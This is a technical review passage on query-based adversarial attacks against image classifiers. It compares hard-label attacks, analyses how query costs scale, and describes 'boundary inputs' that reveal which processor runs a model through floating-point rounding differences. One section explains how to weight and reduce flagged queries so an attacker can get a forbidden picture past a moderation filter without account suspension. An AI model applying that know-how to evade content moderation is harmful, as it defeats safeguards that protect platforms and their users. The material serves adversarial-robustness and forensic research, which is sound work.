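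The exponent differs for other attacks on the same network. GeoDA estimates the boundary's direction the way HopSkipJump does and treats the boundary as flat. CGBA combines such estimates with SurFree's search along circles.

| Attack | L2 at 1,000 units | L2 at 15,000 units | PSNR at 15,000 units | Fitted exponent | Cost multiple per 6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 53.7 | 13.9 | 28.9 dB | −0.51 | 3.9 |
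| SurFree | 9.3 | 2.5 | 43.8 dB | −0.49 | 4.2 |
| GeoDA | 14.2 | 2.4 | 44.2 dB | −0.64 | 2.9 |
| CGBA | 11.6 | 1.4 | 48.9 dB | −0.80 | 2.4 |

HopSkipJump and SurFree have almost the same exponent, but their curves bend in opposite directions. HopSkipJump improves slowly at first, with an exponent of −0.26 between the first two points on its curve, then faster, with −0.68 between the last two. Its poor result also depends on the network attacked. On another network in the same study, it reached 2.24 after 10,000 units, well ahead of SurFree's 4.09.

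The same attack on the same type of network can need quite different numbers of queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, also ran SurFree against a ViT-B/32. Within 5,000 queries it brought 47 per cent of the images to an L2 distance of 5 or less, so the median image needed more than 5,000. On the curve of Salmani and colleagues, the median reaches 5 after roughly 2,000 queries. Salmani and colleagues had changed the family of patterns from which SurFree draws its directions, and the two studies also used different images and settings. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

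Attacks that use gradients still reach smaller distances. With about 10,000 queries, CGBA reached a median L2 distance of 1.0, or 51.8 dB, on the related ViT-B/16. Shirian and colleagues ran a gradient attack on the same architecture, and it succeeded on two thirds of images at 56.8 dB or more. The comparison is rough because the images were different, and the trained weights may have been too.

### When some answers cost more

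The study gives flagged and unflagged queries different weights because they have different consequences for someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a moderation filter. A query that the filter passes has little consequence, but a flagged one may count as a violation. Salmani and colleagues give the example of X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about five to ten violations. Since half the queries in an ordinary label-only attack get flagged, the account would last for about 20 posts.

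They make fewer of the queries that are likely to be flagged. If each flagged query counts as c passed ones, they bisect unevenly, querying a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the misclassified end to the host image's end. They also move the cloud of probes into the misclassified region, so that fewer probes are flagged, and give the flagged ones more weight in the average. At c = 1,000, uneven bisection cut the weighted query count of the line searches by a factor of about 2.5.

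At that ratio, 250,000 units allow only about 500 ordinary queries, and SurFree's median distance was still 16.1 (27.6 dB). Uneven bisection reduced it to 6.35 (35.7 dB). At a ratio of 2, the same change lowered SurFree's distance only from 2.9 to 2.4 after 10,000 units. HopSkipJump's distance fell from 18.3 to 2.7 after the same number of units when its probes were moved, but a ratio of 2 can hardly explain a sevenfold improvement, so the two versions probably differed in some other way as well.

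### Searching over signs

Under an L∞ limit, the searcher can change every pixel value by the same amount r and only has to choose whether each goes up or down. RayS, a 2020 attack, starts with all values going up. It reverses the direction of change in one half of the picture, then in the other, then in quarters and so on, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. ADBA, a successor, saves queries by comparing two reversals directly instead of measuring each one's distance to the boundary by bisection.

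Liu and colleagues' DPAttack changes both the starting signs and the order of the flips. Without using any queries, it draws its first signs from random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the host image. On ResNet-50, the boundary lay at an average r of 0.078 along these starting directions, compared with 0.354 along ADBA's. DPAttack then flips runs of neighbouring values that started with the same sign, rather than fixed halves and quarters.

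Liu and colleagues prove that their starting signs agree with the signs of the true gradient more often than random signs do. The proof replaces the gradient with a random stand-in that has a similar mix of frequencies, and it requires the starting signs to agree with the stand-in by more than the error this replacement introduces. These conditions come close to assuming the result. Their measurements support the reasoning better for some networks than for others. For brightness, the channel to which the networks were most sensitive, the correlation between how strongly a frequency varies in ordinary images and how sensitive the network is to it was 0.81 in ViT-B/32 but only 0.03 in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's correlations in the two colour channels were above 0.9.

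Two further theorems compare flipping runs with flipping fixed halves. If the gradient's signs are constant within contiguous blocks, and the starting signs are right more than half the time, flipping runs gives at least as much expected agreement as flipping fixed halves after any number of queries. The number of queries needed to recover every sign is then proportional to the number of runs that overlap each block. With fixed halves, a block B of |B| values takes on the order of log₂(n/|B|) queries. Liu and colleagues measured about 1 overlapping run per block and 16 to 17 for log₂(n/|B|).

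However, they also found that the largest gradient values in convolutional networks change sign at almost every pixel, so the blocks that matter most are tiny. An ImageNet picture has more than 50,000 blocks, so recovering all the signs would take tens of thousands of queries. The median successful attack on ResNet-50 took only 39, because an attack needs only some of the signs. The theorems also contain no perturbation budget, so they can be used to rank two ways of searching but not to predict how many more queries a tighter limit would require.

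At a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55 per cent of 200 images within 50 queries, 97.5 per cent within 1,000 and all of them within 3,000. ADBA's success rates at the same query limits were 22.5, 93.5 and 99 per cent. However, this budget guarantees a PSNR of only 26 dB. The next table gives results at other budgets against an adversarially trained network, with up to 1,000 queries allowed per attack.

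| L∞ budget | Guaranteed PSNR | ADBA success | DPAttack success | DPAttack queries, mean over successes | DPAttack queries spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20.0 dB | 85.5% | 86.5% | 82 | 240 |
| 0.08 | 21.9 dB | 73.0% | 73.0% | 121 | 490 |
| 0.05 | 26.0 dB | 45.0% | 48.5% | 191 | 1,250 |
| 0.03 | 30.5 dB | 26.0% | 27.0% | 162 | 2,900 |

The mean number of queries over successful attacks is misleading on its own. It falls from 191 to 162 as the perturbation budget tightens from 0.05 to 0.03, because attacks on the difficult images fail and are no longer counted. The last column also includes the queries used by failed attacks, assuming each uses all 1,000. This total rises twelvefold as the budget tightens by 10.5 dB, or about 4.2 times per 6 dB. SurFree has the same multiple, but this is probably a coincidence, since a different query limit would change the 4.2 figure.

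The smallest perturbation budget Liu and colleagues tried was 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels, which guarantees at least 40 dB. In these tests on ImageNet, with up to 500 queries, DPAttack succeeded more often than ADBA but used slightly more queries on average. They attribute the higher query count to the additional difficult images it solved. With only 50 queries, DPAttack's lead over ADBA grew with the perturbation budget, so its better start helps least at small budgets, where changes are hard to see.

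DPAttack also did well under an L2 limit of 5 (37.8 dB). Within 1,000 queries, it fooled ViT-B/32 on 38.5 per cent of images, against 19.5 per cent for SurFree and 11.5 per cent for HopSkipJump. With 5,000 queries, the rates rose to 62, 47 and 29.5 per cent respectively.

### Where the exponent comes from

An exponent near −0.5 follows from the geometry of a flat boundary. Let D be the shortest distance from the host image to the boundary, and ζ the cosine of the angle between the search direction and the shortest path. The distance to the boundary along the search direction is D/ζ. A random direction in n dimensions has a typical cosine of √(2/(πn)), or about 0.002 for a 224×224 colour image, so random noise must be much larger than a gradient step to reach the boundary.

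Averaging the labels of N probes improves the cosine. Each probe contributes about √(2/πn) along the shortest path, always with the correct sign, while its other components mostly cancel out. As long as N is much smaller than n, the distance is

r ≈ D · √(πn / 2N)

and four times as many probes halve it. SurFree arrives at the same exponent by another route. After k random planes it has in effect searched a random subspace of k dimensions, so its distance is about D · √(n/k), the scaling that Fawzi and colleagues derived. For an attack that searches only among smooth patterns, n is the number of those patterns, and D is the shortest distance they can achieve. In both cases the curve flattens as r approaches D, which is one possible reason for the rising cost in SurFree's later rows.

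Using labels at the boundary is far more efficient than guessing the gradient's direction blindly. Liu and colleagues calculate how many random sign patterns it would take on a CIFAR-10 image to have an even chance that one has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. Their bound gives about 15 trillion, and a normal approximation gives about 50 million. Averaging labels at a flat boundary reaches the same cosine with about 50 probes.

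No label-only method can do much better than averaging if the boundary is flat and its orientation is completely unknown. After Q queries with two possible answers each, there are at most 2^Q different sequences of answers, and so at most 2^Q directions in which the search can end. Any one of these directions has a chance of at most exp(−nζ²/2) of having a cosine of ζ or more with the shortest path. To reach a distance r at least half the time, a search therefore needs

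Q ≥ 0.72 · n · (D/r)² − 1

Averaging needs about 1.57 · n · (D/r)² queries, roughly twice as many. With 10,000 queries on a 224×224 colour image, a searcher with no prior knowledge cannot expect to get closer than about 3.3 times the minimum distance, and averaging gets to about 5 times. Real attacks can beat this limit if they start with useful knowledge, for example that networks are more sensitive to smooth patterns than to fine ones.

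Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, give a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs against classifiers in general. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundaries, which measures how uncertain the attacker is about where they lie before making any queries. They treat white-box access as the limit of infinitely many queries, when the attacker knows the classifier exactly. Calculating the bound for a vision transformer would require the entropy of its boundaries, which is very hard to estimate for a trained network.

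The convergence proofs for individual attacks concern a different stage of the search. According to Salmani and colleagues, HopSkipJump's cosine after t rounds is at least 1 − c·t^(−m), where c is an unspecified constant and m lies between 0 and ½. On a flat boundary, the excess over the minimum distance therefore eventually shrinks about as fast as t^(−m). The bound is stated in rounds rather than queries, and it is informative only once c·t^(−m) is below 1. HopSkipJump's median of 13.9 on ViT-B/32 was about ten times CGBA's, so the search was still far from the final stage that the bound describes.

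GeoDA (Rahmati and colleagues, 2020) proves that its search converges to the smallest L2 perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded. It also shows how to divide a fixed number of queries among the rounds, with more for the later ones. Sign-OPT (Cheng and colleagues, 2019) searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. It tries about 200 small random changes to the direction and queries each one once, at the current distance, to find out whether the boundary is closer or farther away in that direction. For a sufficiently smooth boundary, its analysis bounds the slope, which is how quickly the distance to the boundary changes with direction, at the order of √(n/T) after T rounds. A slope near zero means that small changes of direction no longer help, but a much closer error may exist in a quite different direction.

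None of these three proofs predicts the measured curves. The flat-boundary calculation does better, giving the average exponents of SurFree and HopSkipJump almost exactly, but it cannot produce anything steeper than −0.5. GeoDA's −0.64, CGBA's −0.80 and the first stretch of SurFree's curve are all steeper. The queries an attack uses to find its first misclassified image may account for part of the extra steepness, because they make up a larger share of the total when the total is small. HopSkipJump's slow start needs another explanation. Its perturbations at that stage were so large, at around 17 dB, that there is little reason to expect a flat boundary between the perturbed images and the host image.

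## Boundary inputs that tell processors apart

A boundary input must lie between the decision boundaries that two processors compute from the same trained model. The gap is extremely narrow because the processors work on the same numbers and differ mainly in how they group and order the additions.

### Why the last digits differ

Möller and colleagues show the effect of the order of addition with a 100 by 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The squares of the entries add up to exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 returns 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 returns 0.99999905, because the two chips run different matrix multiplication code and group the terms differently. In the 32-bit format, the first result is one representable number below 1 and the second is sixteen below.

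Library writers are free to choose the grouping because BLAS, the standard interface for matrix arithmetic, specifies each operation's inputs and outputs but not the order of the steps. It allows any algorithm whose results are "close enough" to those of the textbook method, as Möller and colleagues note in their study of linear algebra libraries. The libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit into a processor's fast memory and add up the results block by block. On one Intel Xeon, the OpenBLAS library uses blocks of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers. On a processor with less fast memory or different instructions, the blocks differ, and so do the partial sums.

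Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how common such differences are. They ran the same image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 platforms, each defined by its processor type, number of cores and amount of memory. A single input produced up to 26 different lists of confidences. The 64 platforms that used ordinary processors (CPUs) formed 3 to 16 groups with identical results, depending on the model. The other 11 used graphics processors (GPUs), and no two of them gave identical results.

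On CPUs, the groups mostly followed the width of the SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. A 256-bit register holds eight 32-bit numbers and a 512-bit register holds sixteen, so a long sum can be split into eight or sixteen partial sums, and the two splits round differently. Among machines with two cores, Intel's Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge processors formed one group, Haswell and Broadwell a second, Skylake and Cascade Lake a third, and Ice Lake a fourth. AMD's Rome and Milan formed a fifth, though general design differences may explain that group instead of SIMD width.

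The number of cores also affects the results, because with more cores each has less work, and eventually too little to use the widest instructions. The five groups became four on machines with four cores and three on machines with sixteen, where every Intel type from Haswell onwards gave the same result. A boundary input that separates Broadwell from Skylake on small cloud machines may therefore fail to separate them on large ones.

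On GPUs, results differed mainly because of the algorithm chosen for convolution, the operation that slides small filters across an image. Several algorithms compute the same convolution but round differently. TensorFlow, the software used in the study, times the candidates on random data just before the first prediction and keeps the fastest for each layer. A GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 produced identical results through the first 16 convolutions. In the last three, the GTX 1650 switched to the Winograd algorithm, which transforms the numbers first so that it needs fewer multiplications, and the results diverged.

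In a 2021 forensic study, Schlögl and colleagues had already separated the plan of a computation from the hardware that runs it. They used a version of TensorFlow that stores the plan in a file. The same plan gave identical results on all three of their local machines. For the two larger models, plans prepared on different machines gave different results even when run on the same machine. The order of operations therefore accounted for all the differences in this test, though three machines are a small sample.

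Many deviations disappear before they reach the output. ReLU units erase differences between negative values, and pooling layers merge neighbouring values. More multiplications generally mean larger deviations, but in one network a convolution in the middle reduced the number of distinct results.

Even when a deviation changes the confidences, it rarely changes the label. If 1 per cent of natural images have a confidence gap below 0.1, and those gaps are spread evenly over that range, then only about one image in ten million has a gap below 10⁻⁶, which is the scale of the differences between these processors. The few label changes that do occur are not visible in accuracy figures. According to *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), two software backends for a language model can have the same accuracy while answering different questions correctly.

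Small numerical differences can change a close ranking as easily as a close label. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes an object detector that selected different boxes on a CPU and a GPU, although the numbers agreed to within 10⁻⁵. The candidate boxes were in a different order on each processor, and sorting them in a fixed way before the selection removed the disagreement.

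### How thin the gap is

In the example where an Intel Sandy Bridge processor classified a perturbed shirt image as a coat, the model's confidence in the original image was 95.59 per cent, so no other class had more than 4.41 per cent. The logit of "shirt" therefore exceeded every other by at least ln(95.59/4.41), or about 3.1. Near a tie at 50 per cent each, a confidence gap of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a logit lead of 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the lead shrinks evenly along the path from the original image to the boundary, the gap is below 10⁻⁶ for less than a millionth of that path.

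Stopping inside the strip, rather than just before or just after it, therefore changes the length of the perturbation by less than a millionth and the PSNR by less than 0.00001 dB, but it takes more steps. A search that halves the confidence gap at each step needs 20 steps to bring it from 1 to 10⁻⁶, and a little over 23 to reach 10⁻⁷. A strip a tenth as wide would take three or four more steps and still add no measurable distortion.

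Halving can't continue much further, because the confidences are rounded as well. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a gap of 10⁻⁷ between the two leading classes is only three or four steps wide. Small changes to the image then change the gap in irregular jumps that differ from processor to processor, and the searcher has to try points until one lands between the processors' boundaries.

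### The first boundary inputs

Both Innsbruck papers of 2021 use a modified version of the iterative fast gradient sign method. Let G be the confidence gap, α a fixed step size and m the model's score for the correct class. Each step is

x_i = x_{i−1} + c · G · α · sign(∇ₓ m(x_{i−1}))

where c is −1 while the model is right and +1 once it is wrong. The image moves towards the boundary, turns back if it crosses, and takes smaller steps as the gap closes. The length of the gradient could also have served as a guide to the remaining distance, but the gap was the measure they chose.

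In the forensic study, Schlögl and colleagues ran this search for up to 300 steps or until the gap fell below 10⁻⁸. When the two leading classes both score between 0.25 and 0.5, this limit requires an exact tie, because the smallest nonzero gap in that range is 3 × 10⁻⁸. The step rule uses only one machine's predictions and gradients, so it can bring an image close to that machine's boundary but cannot target the space between two machines' boundaries. The researchers made 100 attempts on each of three collections and published one successful example from each.

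| Collection | Attempts with a label flip | PSNR of the example | Gap on Intel Coffee Lake | Gap on AMD Ryzen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 48 of 100 | 25.55 dB | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FMNIST | 12 of 100 | 37.69 dB | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 100 | 57.18 dB | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The success rates differ by far more than chance would explain, but with three successes in 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 8 per cent. The models also grew more complex from one collection to the next, so the pictures may not be the only cause of the decline.

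On the AMD machine, two classes tie exactly for the FMNIST example, so its label presumably depends on which class the software lists first. The MNIST example has an RMS change of about 13 grey levels, which is too much to call invisible. Schlögl and colleagues claim only that such images could pass a manual inspection for plausibility, which even a visibly noisy digit might do.

### Cheap steps first, costly steps last

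In *iNNformant*, Schlögl and colleagues included the other processors in the search, looking for inputs that one of four processor groups labels differently from all the others. The groups were AMD Rome, Intel Sandy and Ivy Bridge, Intel Haswell and Broadwell, and Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake. A set of boundary inputs can identify any of the four if it contains at least one such input for each group.

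The search has two phases. The local phase takes up to 2,000 steps on a machine in the laboratory, until the gap is below 10⁻⁶ or ideally 10⁻⁷. The remote phase takes up to 500 more steps, each of which requests results from every cloud machine. The remote machines were slower and much more expensive to use, so the search covers nearly all the distance locally. The same algorithm could start remotely with an untouched image, but every step would then use the remote machines.

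In the remote phase with only two processors, the search ends once their labels differ. While the labels agree, the search takes the gradient from the processor with the smaller gap and makes another step of the same kind. If both labels flip together, the image has jumped over the whole strip where the labels differ, and the sign c reverses the next step.

With four groups, the search also has to choose which boundary to cross:

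1. Sort the processors by the label they return, and take the label with the fewest processors.
2. If that label comes from a single group, and from all of that group's machines, stop.
3. If all processors agree, step towards the boundary of the one with the smallest gap.
4. Otherwise, look only at the processors in the minority, and step towards the boundary of the one with the second-largest gap.

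Suppose two processors classify an image as "coat" and the others classify it as "shirt". The image has then crossed the boundaries of those two processors, and the one with the larger gap has its boundary farther back. Moving the image back across only the nearer boundary changes the answer of the processor with the smaller gap to "shirt", leaving one processor that classifies the image as "coat".

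Along any one path, the search can single out only the processor whose boundary comes first or last, because a processor with its boundary in the middle always shares its label with a neighbour. The searcher cannot choose in advance which group to single out, and needs a different host image if the wanted processor's boundary lies in the middle. Switching images worked well enough in practice, because each group's boundary came first or last for a fair share of them.

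### What 400 images per collection produced

Schlögl and colleagues tried 400 randomly chosen test images from each of FMNIST and CIFAR-10, with one ResNet classifier per collection.

| | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70.5% | 28.25% |
| Successes singling out AMD Rome | 29.5% | 21.2% |
| Sandy and Ivy Bridge | 28.5% | 28.3% |
| Haswell and Broadwell | 26.3% | 32.7% |
| Skylake and Cascade Lake | 15.7% | 17.7% |
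| Lowest PSNR | 38.71 dB | 48.28 dB |
| Lower quartile | 46.37 dB | 54.76 dB |
| Upper quartile | 55.75 dB | 66.65 dB |
| Highest PSNR | 83.49 dB | 81.48 dB |
| Lowest PSNR in the best identifying set | 70.93 dB | 77.05 dB |

The success rates are well above the 12 and 3 per cent in the forensic study, even though singling out one group is harder than producing any disagreement. Feedback from the remote processors probably explains much of the improvement, but the new search could also take far more steps and ran on different machines.

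The perturbations in the best identifying sets are much fainter than the FMNIST median of 50.10 dB. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the weakest have L2 norms of 0.0080 on FMNIST and 0.0078 on CIFAR-10, so the 6 dB difference between them comes almost entirely from CIFAR-10 images having more pixel values.

The successful inputs mostly involve classes that look alike. In about 35 per cent of the FMNIST successes, the singled-out processor labelled the image "shirt", most often when the others labelled it pullover, coat, dress or T-shirt. On CIFAR-10, the most common pairs were airplane and ship, and airplane and truck. Starting from pictures in easily confused classes may therefore save time, although the published figures do not show how many attempts in each class failed.

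Failed runs account for much of the search effort. Each uses all 500 remote steps, because the remote phase ends early only on success. On FMNIST, there were about 0.42 failures per success, which adds roughly 210 wasted remote steps per boundary input. On CIFAR-10, there were about 2.5 failures per success, which adds roughly 1,270. Zhang and colleagues call the two-phase search inefficient, citing the low CIFAR-10 success rate. However, splitting the search into phases saves remote queries, and most of the waste occurs after the image has reached the boundary.

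The search found no boundary inputs in reasonable time on ImageNet, where the images are larger and the model is more complex. Schlögl and colleagues give no detailed explanation. A narrower strip seems unlikely to be the cause, because deviations tend to grow with the number of multiplications. But each step takes longer on a larger model, and a step size that works for one network can fail on another.

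### Why longer searches ended with lower PSNR

In *iNNformant*, the longest searches tended to end with the lowest PSNR, especially on FMNIST, whereas a longer search with DDN or the label-only attacks produces a better image. Schlögl and colleagues explain that difficult images need stronger perturbations to reach a boundary. The number of local steps also rose with the number of remote steps, which they take as a sign that the difficulty lies in the image itself.

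The step rule shows how the two are connected. Let s be the amount by which the gap closes when every pixel value moves by one unit in the right direction. A step moves each pixel value by α · G, so it closes the gap by α · s · G, and the next gap is

G_next = (1 − α·s) · G

If α·s is between 0 and 1, every step removes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If it is exactly 1, one step would reach a straight boundary, as in Newton's method. When α·s is above 2, the gap grows with every step and the image bounces from one side of the boundary to the other. Schlögl and colleagues set α to 0.0001 and warn about bouncing and stalling.

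For small values of α·s, shrinking the gap from 1 to 10⁻⁶ takes about 13.8/(α·s) steps, and each pixel value changes by a total of 1/s. An image on which the gap closes more slowly therefore needs more steps and a proportionally larger perturbation. If it needs twice as many steps, it also needs twice the RMS change, which lowers the PSNR by 6 dB.

This model is rough because it assumes that the gap closes evenly and the gradient's signs stay the same, but its numbers are realistic. In the model, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a search of 345 steps ends at a PSNR of 52 dB. The actual FMNIST searches typically took a few hundred local steps and a few dozen remote ones, and their mean PSNR was 52.1 dB.

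In the model, the first third of the search steps closes 99 per cent of the gap and adds nearly all the distortion. The other two thirds change the PSNR by less than 0.1 dB, so stopping a long search after the first third would produce a failed boundary input that looks just as distorted.

The link between the total number of steps and PSNR was much weaker on CIFAR-10, probably because the number of remote steps varied widely there. Remote steps take place almost on the boundary, so they can make a search much longer with hardly any effect on PSNR. On CIFAR-10, 15.3 per cent of the successes needed more remote steps than local ones, compared with a single case on FMNIST.

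Rounding in the pixel values also causes stalling. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and adding less than half of that changes nothing. With α at 0.0001, steps become that small once the gap falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the brighter pixels stop changing long before the search reaches its target. Darker pixels still change because smaller numbers are spaced more closely. When two successive predictions are identical, the algorithm multiplies the step by a factor that grows exponentially until the prediction changes again.

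### The price of a stricter limit

The step rule does not use PSNR, so the search cannot use extra computation to make the perturbation of a given image fainter. Someone who wants a higher PSNR has to discard the inputs that fall short and try more host images.

The number of starts needed is easiest to work out for Skylake and Cascade Lake, the group that came up least often. On FMNIST, about one start in nine produced an input for this group (0.705 × 0.1566 = 0.110). The chance that N starts all fail to produce one is (1 − 0.110)^N, which drops below 1 per cent at N = 40. Schlögl and colleagues also arrive at 40. Because the other groups are more common, 40 starts also give a 99 per cent chance of a complete identifying set.

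If the searcher accepts only the quarter of successes with the highest PSNR, the chance per start falls to 0.0276 and the number of starts rises to 165. The table shows the same calculation for the other quartiles.

| Collection | PSNR limit | Successes kept | Starts for 99% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | none | 100% | 40 |
| FMNIST | 46.37 dB | 75% | 54 |
| FMNIST | 50.10 dB | 50% | 82 |
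| FMNIST | 55.75 dB | 25% | 165 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 100% | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.76 dB | 75% | 121 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.65 dB | 25% | 367 |

(The paper gives 85 starts for CIFAR-10 without a limit. It rounds the number of successes needed up to 24 and divides by the success rate, which slightly underestimates the number of starts.)

Over this range, tightening the limit by 6 dB roughly doubles the number of starts. This doubling cannot continue indefinitely, because few host images lie very close to a boundary. In the identifying set with a minimum of 70.93 dB, for example, only one of the 400 FMNIST images reached that level for at least one of the four groups. At a rate of one in 400, another searcher would need about 1,840 starts to be 99 per cent sure of finding a similar input for that group. That rate is estimated from a single success, so it could easily be several times too high or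 too low.

All the figures in the table depend on the assumption that an input's PSNR is unrelated to which group it singles out. The paper does not report PSNR by group, so its results cannot confirm this. But the assumption is plausible, because the distance to the boundary determines the PSNR, while the order of the processors' boundaries within the last millionth of the path determines the group.

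Discarding poor images could also take much less work than the number of starts suggests. The PSNR is almost final by the end of the local phase, so a searcher could check it then and drop poor images before running any remote steps. If poor and good images are equally likely to succeed, only about 41 of the 165 FMNIST starts would go on to the remote phase, and the rest would need only local computation.

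Including PSNR in the search should work better still. The sign method changes every pixel value by the same amount, which minimises the L2 norm only if all pixel values matter equally. If their weights in a linear model follow a normal distribution, a step along the gradient reaches the boundary with a PSNR about 2 dB higher. A search such as DDN could get close to the boundary, and a few dozen small steps could then bring the input into the strip. Schlögl and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is "in no way optimal" and suggest borrowing from other adversarial attacks.

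### Processors without a fixed gap between them

No search can separate two processors that return identical bits. In the forensic study, Intel's Coffee Lake and Kaby Lake processors agreed on all three models. Zhang and colleagues could create images that separate an Nvidia RTX 8000 from an H100, but not from an RTX 2080 Ti, which has the same compute capability (Nvidia's version number for a chip's features) and a similar number of matrix units. Möller and colleagues found that an A100 and a virtual partition of an A100 gave identical results on a ResNet but differed on some other models.

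Numerical precision also affects which processors can be told apart. When Schlögl and colleagues converted one network from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, the CPU platforms fell into four groups instead of nine. With 16-bit numbers there were three groups, and AMD Rome machines appeared in all of them, depending on the number of cores. A boundary input made for one number format may therefore separate different machines, or none, in another format.

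Another problem is that some machines do not reproduce their own results. The CPUs in the Innsbruck experiments always gave the same results, but 39 of the 99 GPU outputs in the 75-platform study varied from run to run. TensorFlow times each convolution algorithm only once, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it chooses. In 33 sessions with the same model and input, an Nvidia P100 used six sequences of algorithms and produced four different results. Its decision boundary therefore had at least four versions, and the same chip can give either label to an input that lies between them.

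Even with the algorithm fixed, the order of additions can vary if many threads add to a shared total as they finish. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied this with a linear classifier of 1,000 inputs on an H100. They placed points exactly on the boundary, then moved them away in steps of 10⁻¹² and repeated each prediction 1,000 times. The labels stopped flipping after 700 steps. When they instead simulated every order that could make a difference, the labels kept flipping until step 2,400.

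The absolute distances depend on the scale of the inputs, but the ratio shows that repeated testing can miss possible flips. A thousand runs covered less than a third of the range in which a flip is possible. Some flips occurred only once in a thousand runs, so an input that seems stable in testing can still change its label later. A reliable boundary input must lie in the gap between the two processors' unstable bands, and there may be no gap if the bands overlap.

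On a shared service, other customers' requests can have a similar effect. GPU software chooses the order of additions according to the shape of the matrices, and the shape depends on how many requests the GPU processes together. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports tests that repeatedly feed a language model's output back into it. When the matrix shapes were fixed, repeated runs were identical to the last bit in all 448 cases. When only the grouping into batches changed, the runs drifted clearly apart in 190 of 192 cases where the loop was chaotic, but stayed close together in 182 of 192 where it was periodic. An ordinary classifier has no such loop to amplify the difference, but even a tiny difference can change the label of a boundary input.

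An auditor can still use an unstable input by sending it repeatedly and counting the labels. Suppose one processor returns "shirt" 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. If the results are independent, about two dozen queries can distinguish the two with an error rate below 5 per cent for each processor. But if the service runs the same algorithm for days and changes it only after a restart, two dozen consecutive queries may all return the same label and give little more information than one.

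## Whole-number pixels and text tokens

The boundary inputs with the highest PSNR no longer work once saved in an 8-bit file, so they are useless to someone who has to upload a picture. When every pixel value must be a whole number, only a limited number of pictures lie near a host image, and a tight PSNR limit leaves very few. Text is made of separate symbols, so it has no equivalent of a slight change to a pixel.

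### What rounding does to a faint perturbation

Rounding moves each pixel value by at most half a grey level. If the fractional parts are evenly distributed, the mean squared error from rounding alone is 1/12, so its PSNR is

10 log₁₀(12 · 255²) ≈ 58.9 dB

Rounding noise lowers the PSNR of a 40 dB perturbation by about 0.06 dB and that of a 50 dB perturbation by about 0.5 dB. For much fainter perturbations, rounding no longer behaves like added noise, because it erases every change of less than half a grey level. If a perturbation changes every pixel value by the same amount, rounding erases it above 54.2 dB. Just below 54.2 dB, rounding increases every change to a full grey level, which lowers the PSNR to 48.1 dB.

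*Walking on the Edge* (2019) compares attacks with and without the requirement that pixel values be whole numbers. The requirement made almost no difference to attacks with large distortion. But projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack failed with rounding in cases where they succeeded without it. Attacks that minimise distortion stop just past the decision boundary, and rounding can move the image back across it.

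A linear model shows why rounding is a much bigger problem for boundary inputs than for adversarial examples. If the rounding errors are independent, they move the image towards or away from the boundary by about 0.29 grey levels, however many pixels it has. Suppose the boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.23, or 59 grey levels, from a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation 1 per cent longer than that is less than 0.1 dB larger, and it still crosses the boundary after rounding about 98 per cent of the time.

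A boundary input has no such margin, because it must land in the strip between the two processors' boundaries, and an image that overshoots misses it. If the strip is a millionth as wide as the distance to it, rounding leaves the image inside it only about once in 12,000 tries.

### Counting the pictures that remain

A PSNR limit of τ caps the sum of the squared changes at n · 255² · 10^(−τ/10), in squared grey levels. The smallest possible change to a whole-number value is 1, so this figure is also the largest number of pixel values that can change. For an FMNIST image at 70 dB it is 5.1, so at most 5 of the 784 values can change, each by one grey level. The number of ways to move exactly k values up or down by one level is

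C(n, k) · 2^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k values out of n. The table adds up these counts for every k the limit allows. Changing one value by two levels uses up as much of the limit as four single-level changes, so such pictures add very little to the totals.

| PSNR limit | Values that may change, FMNIST | Candidates, FMNIST | Values that may change, CIFAR-10 | Candidates, CIFAR-10 |
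|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 dB | 16 | 6 × 10³⁷ | 63 | 10¹⁵¹ |
| 70 dB | 5 | 8 × 10¹³ | 19 | 7 × 10⁵⁴ |
| 73 dB | 2 | 1.2 million | 10 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 77 dB | 1 | 1,568 | 3 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

At 10,000 images a second, checking every FMNIST candidate would take about 250 years at 70 dB and two minutes at 73 dB. Above 77.1 dB, the only 8-bit image left is the host image, so the faintest FMNIST boundary input that Schlögl and colleagues found, at 83.49 dB, has no whole-number counterpart.

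An exhaustive search takes less computation under a tighter limit but is also less likely to find a solution, because the remaining candidates are barely closer to the boundary than the original image. With fractional values, a perturbation at 70 dB can move an FMNIST image 2.3 grey levels along the shortest path to the boundary. In a linear model, five whole-number changes move it only 0.18 grey levels along that path if all pixels have equal weight. If the weights follow a normal distribution and the search changes the five pixels with the largest weights, the image moves about 0.5 grey levels. A host image farther than this from the boundary has no solution among its 8 × 10¹³ candidates.

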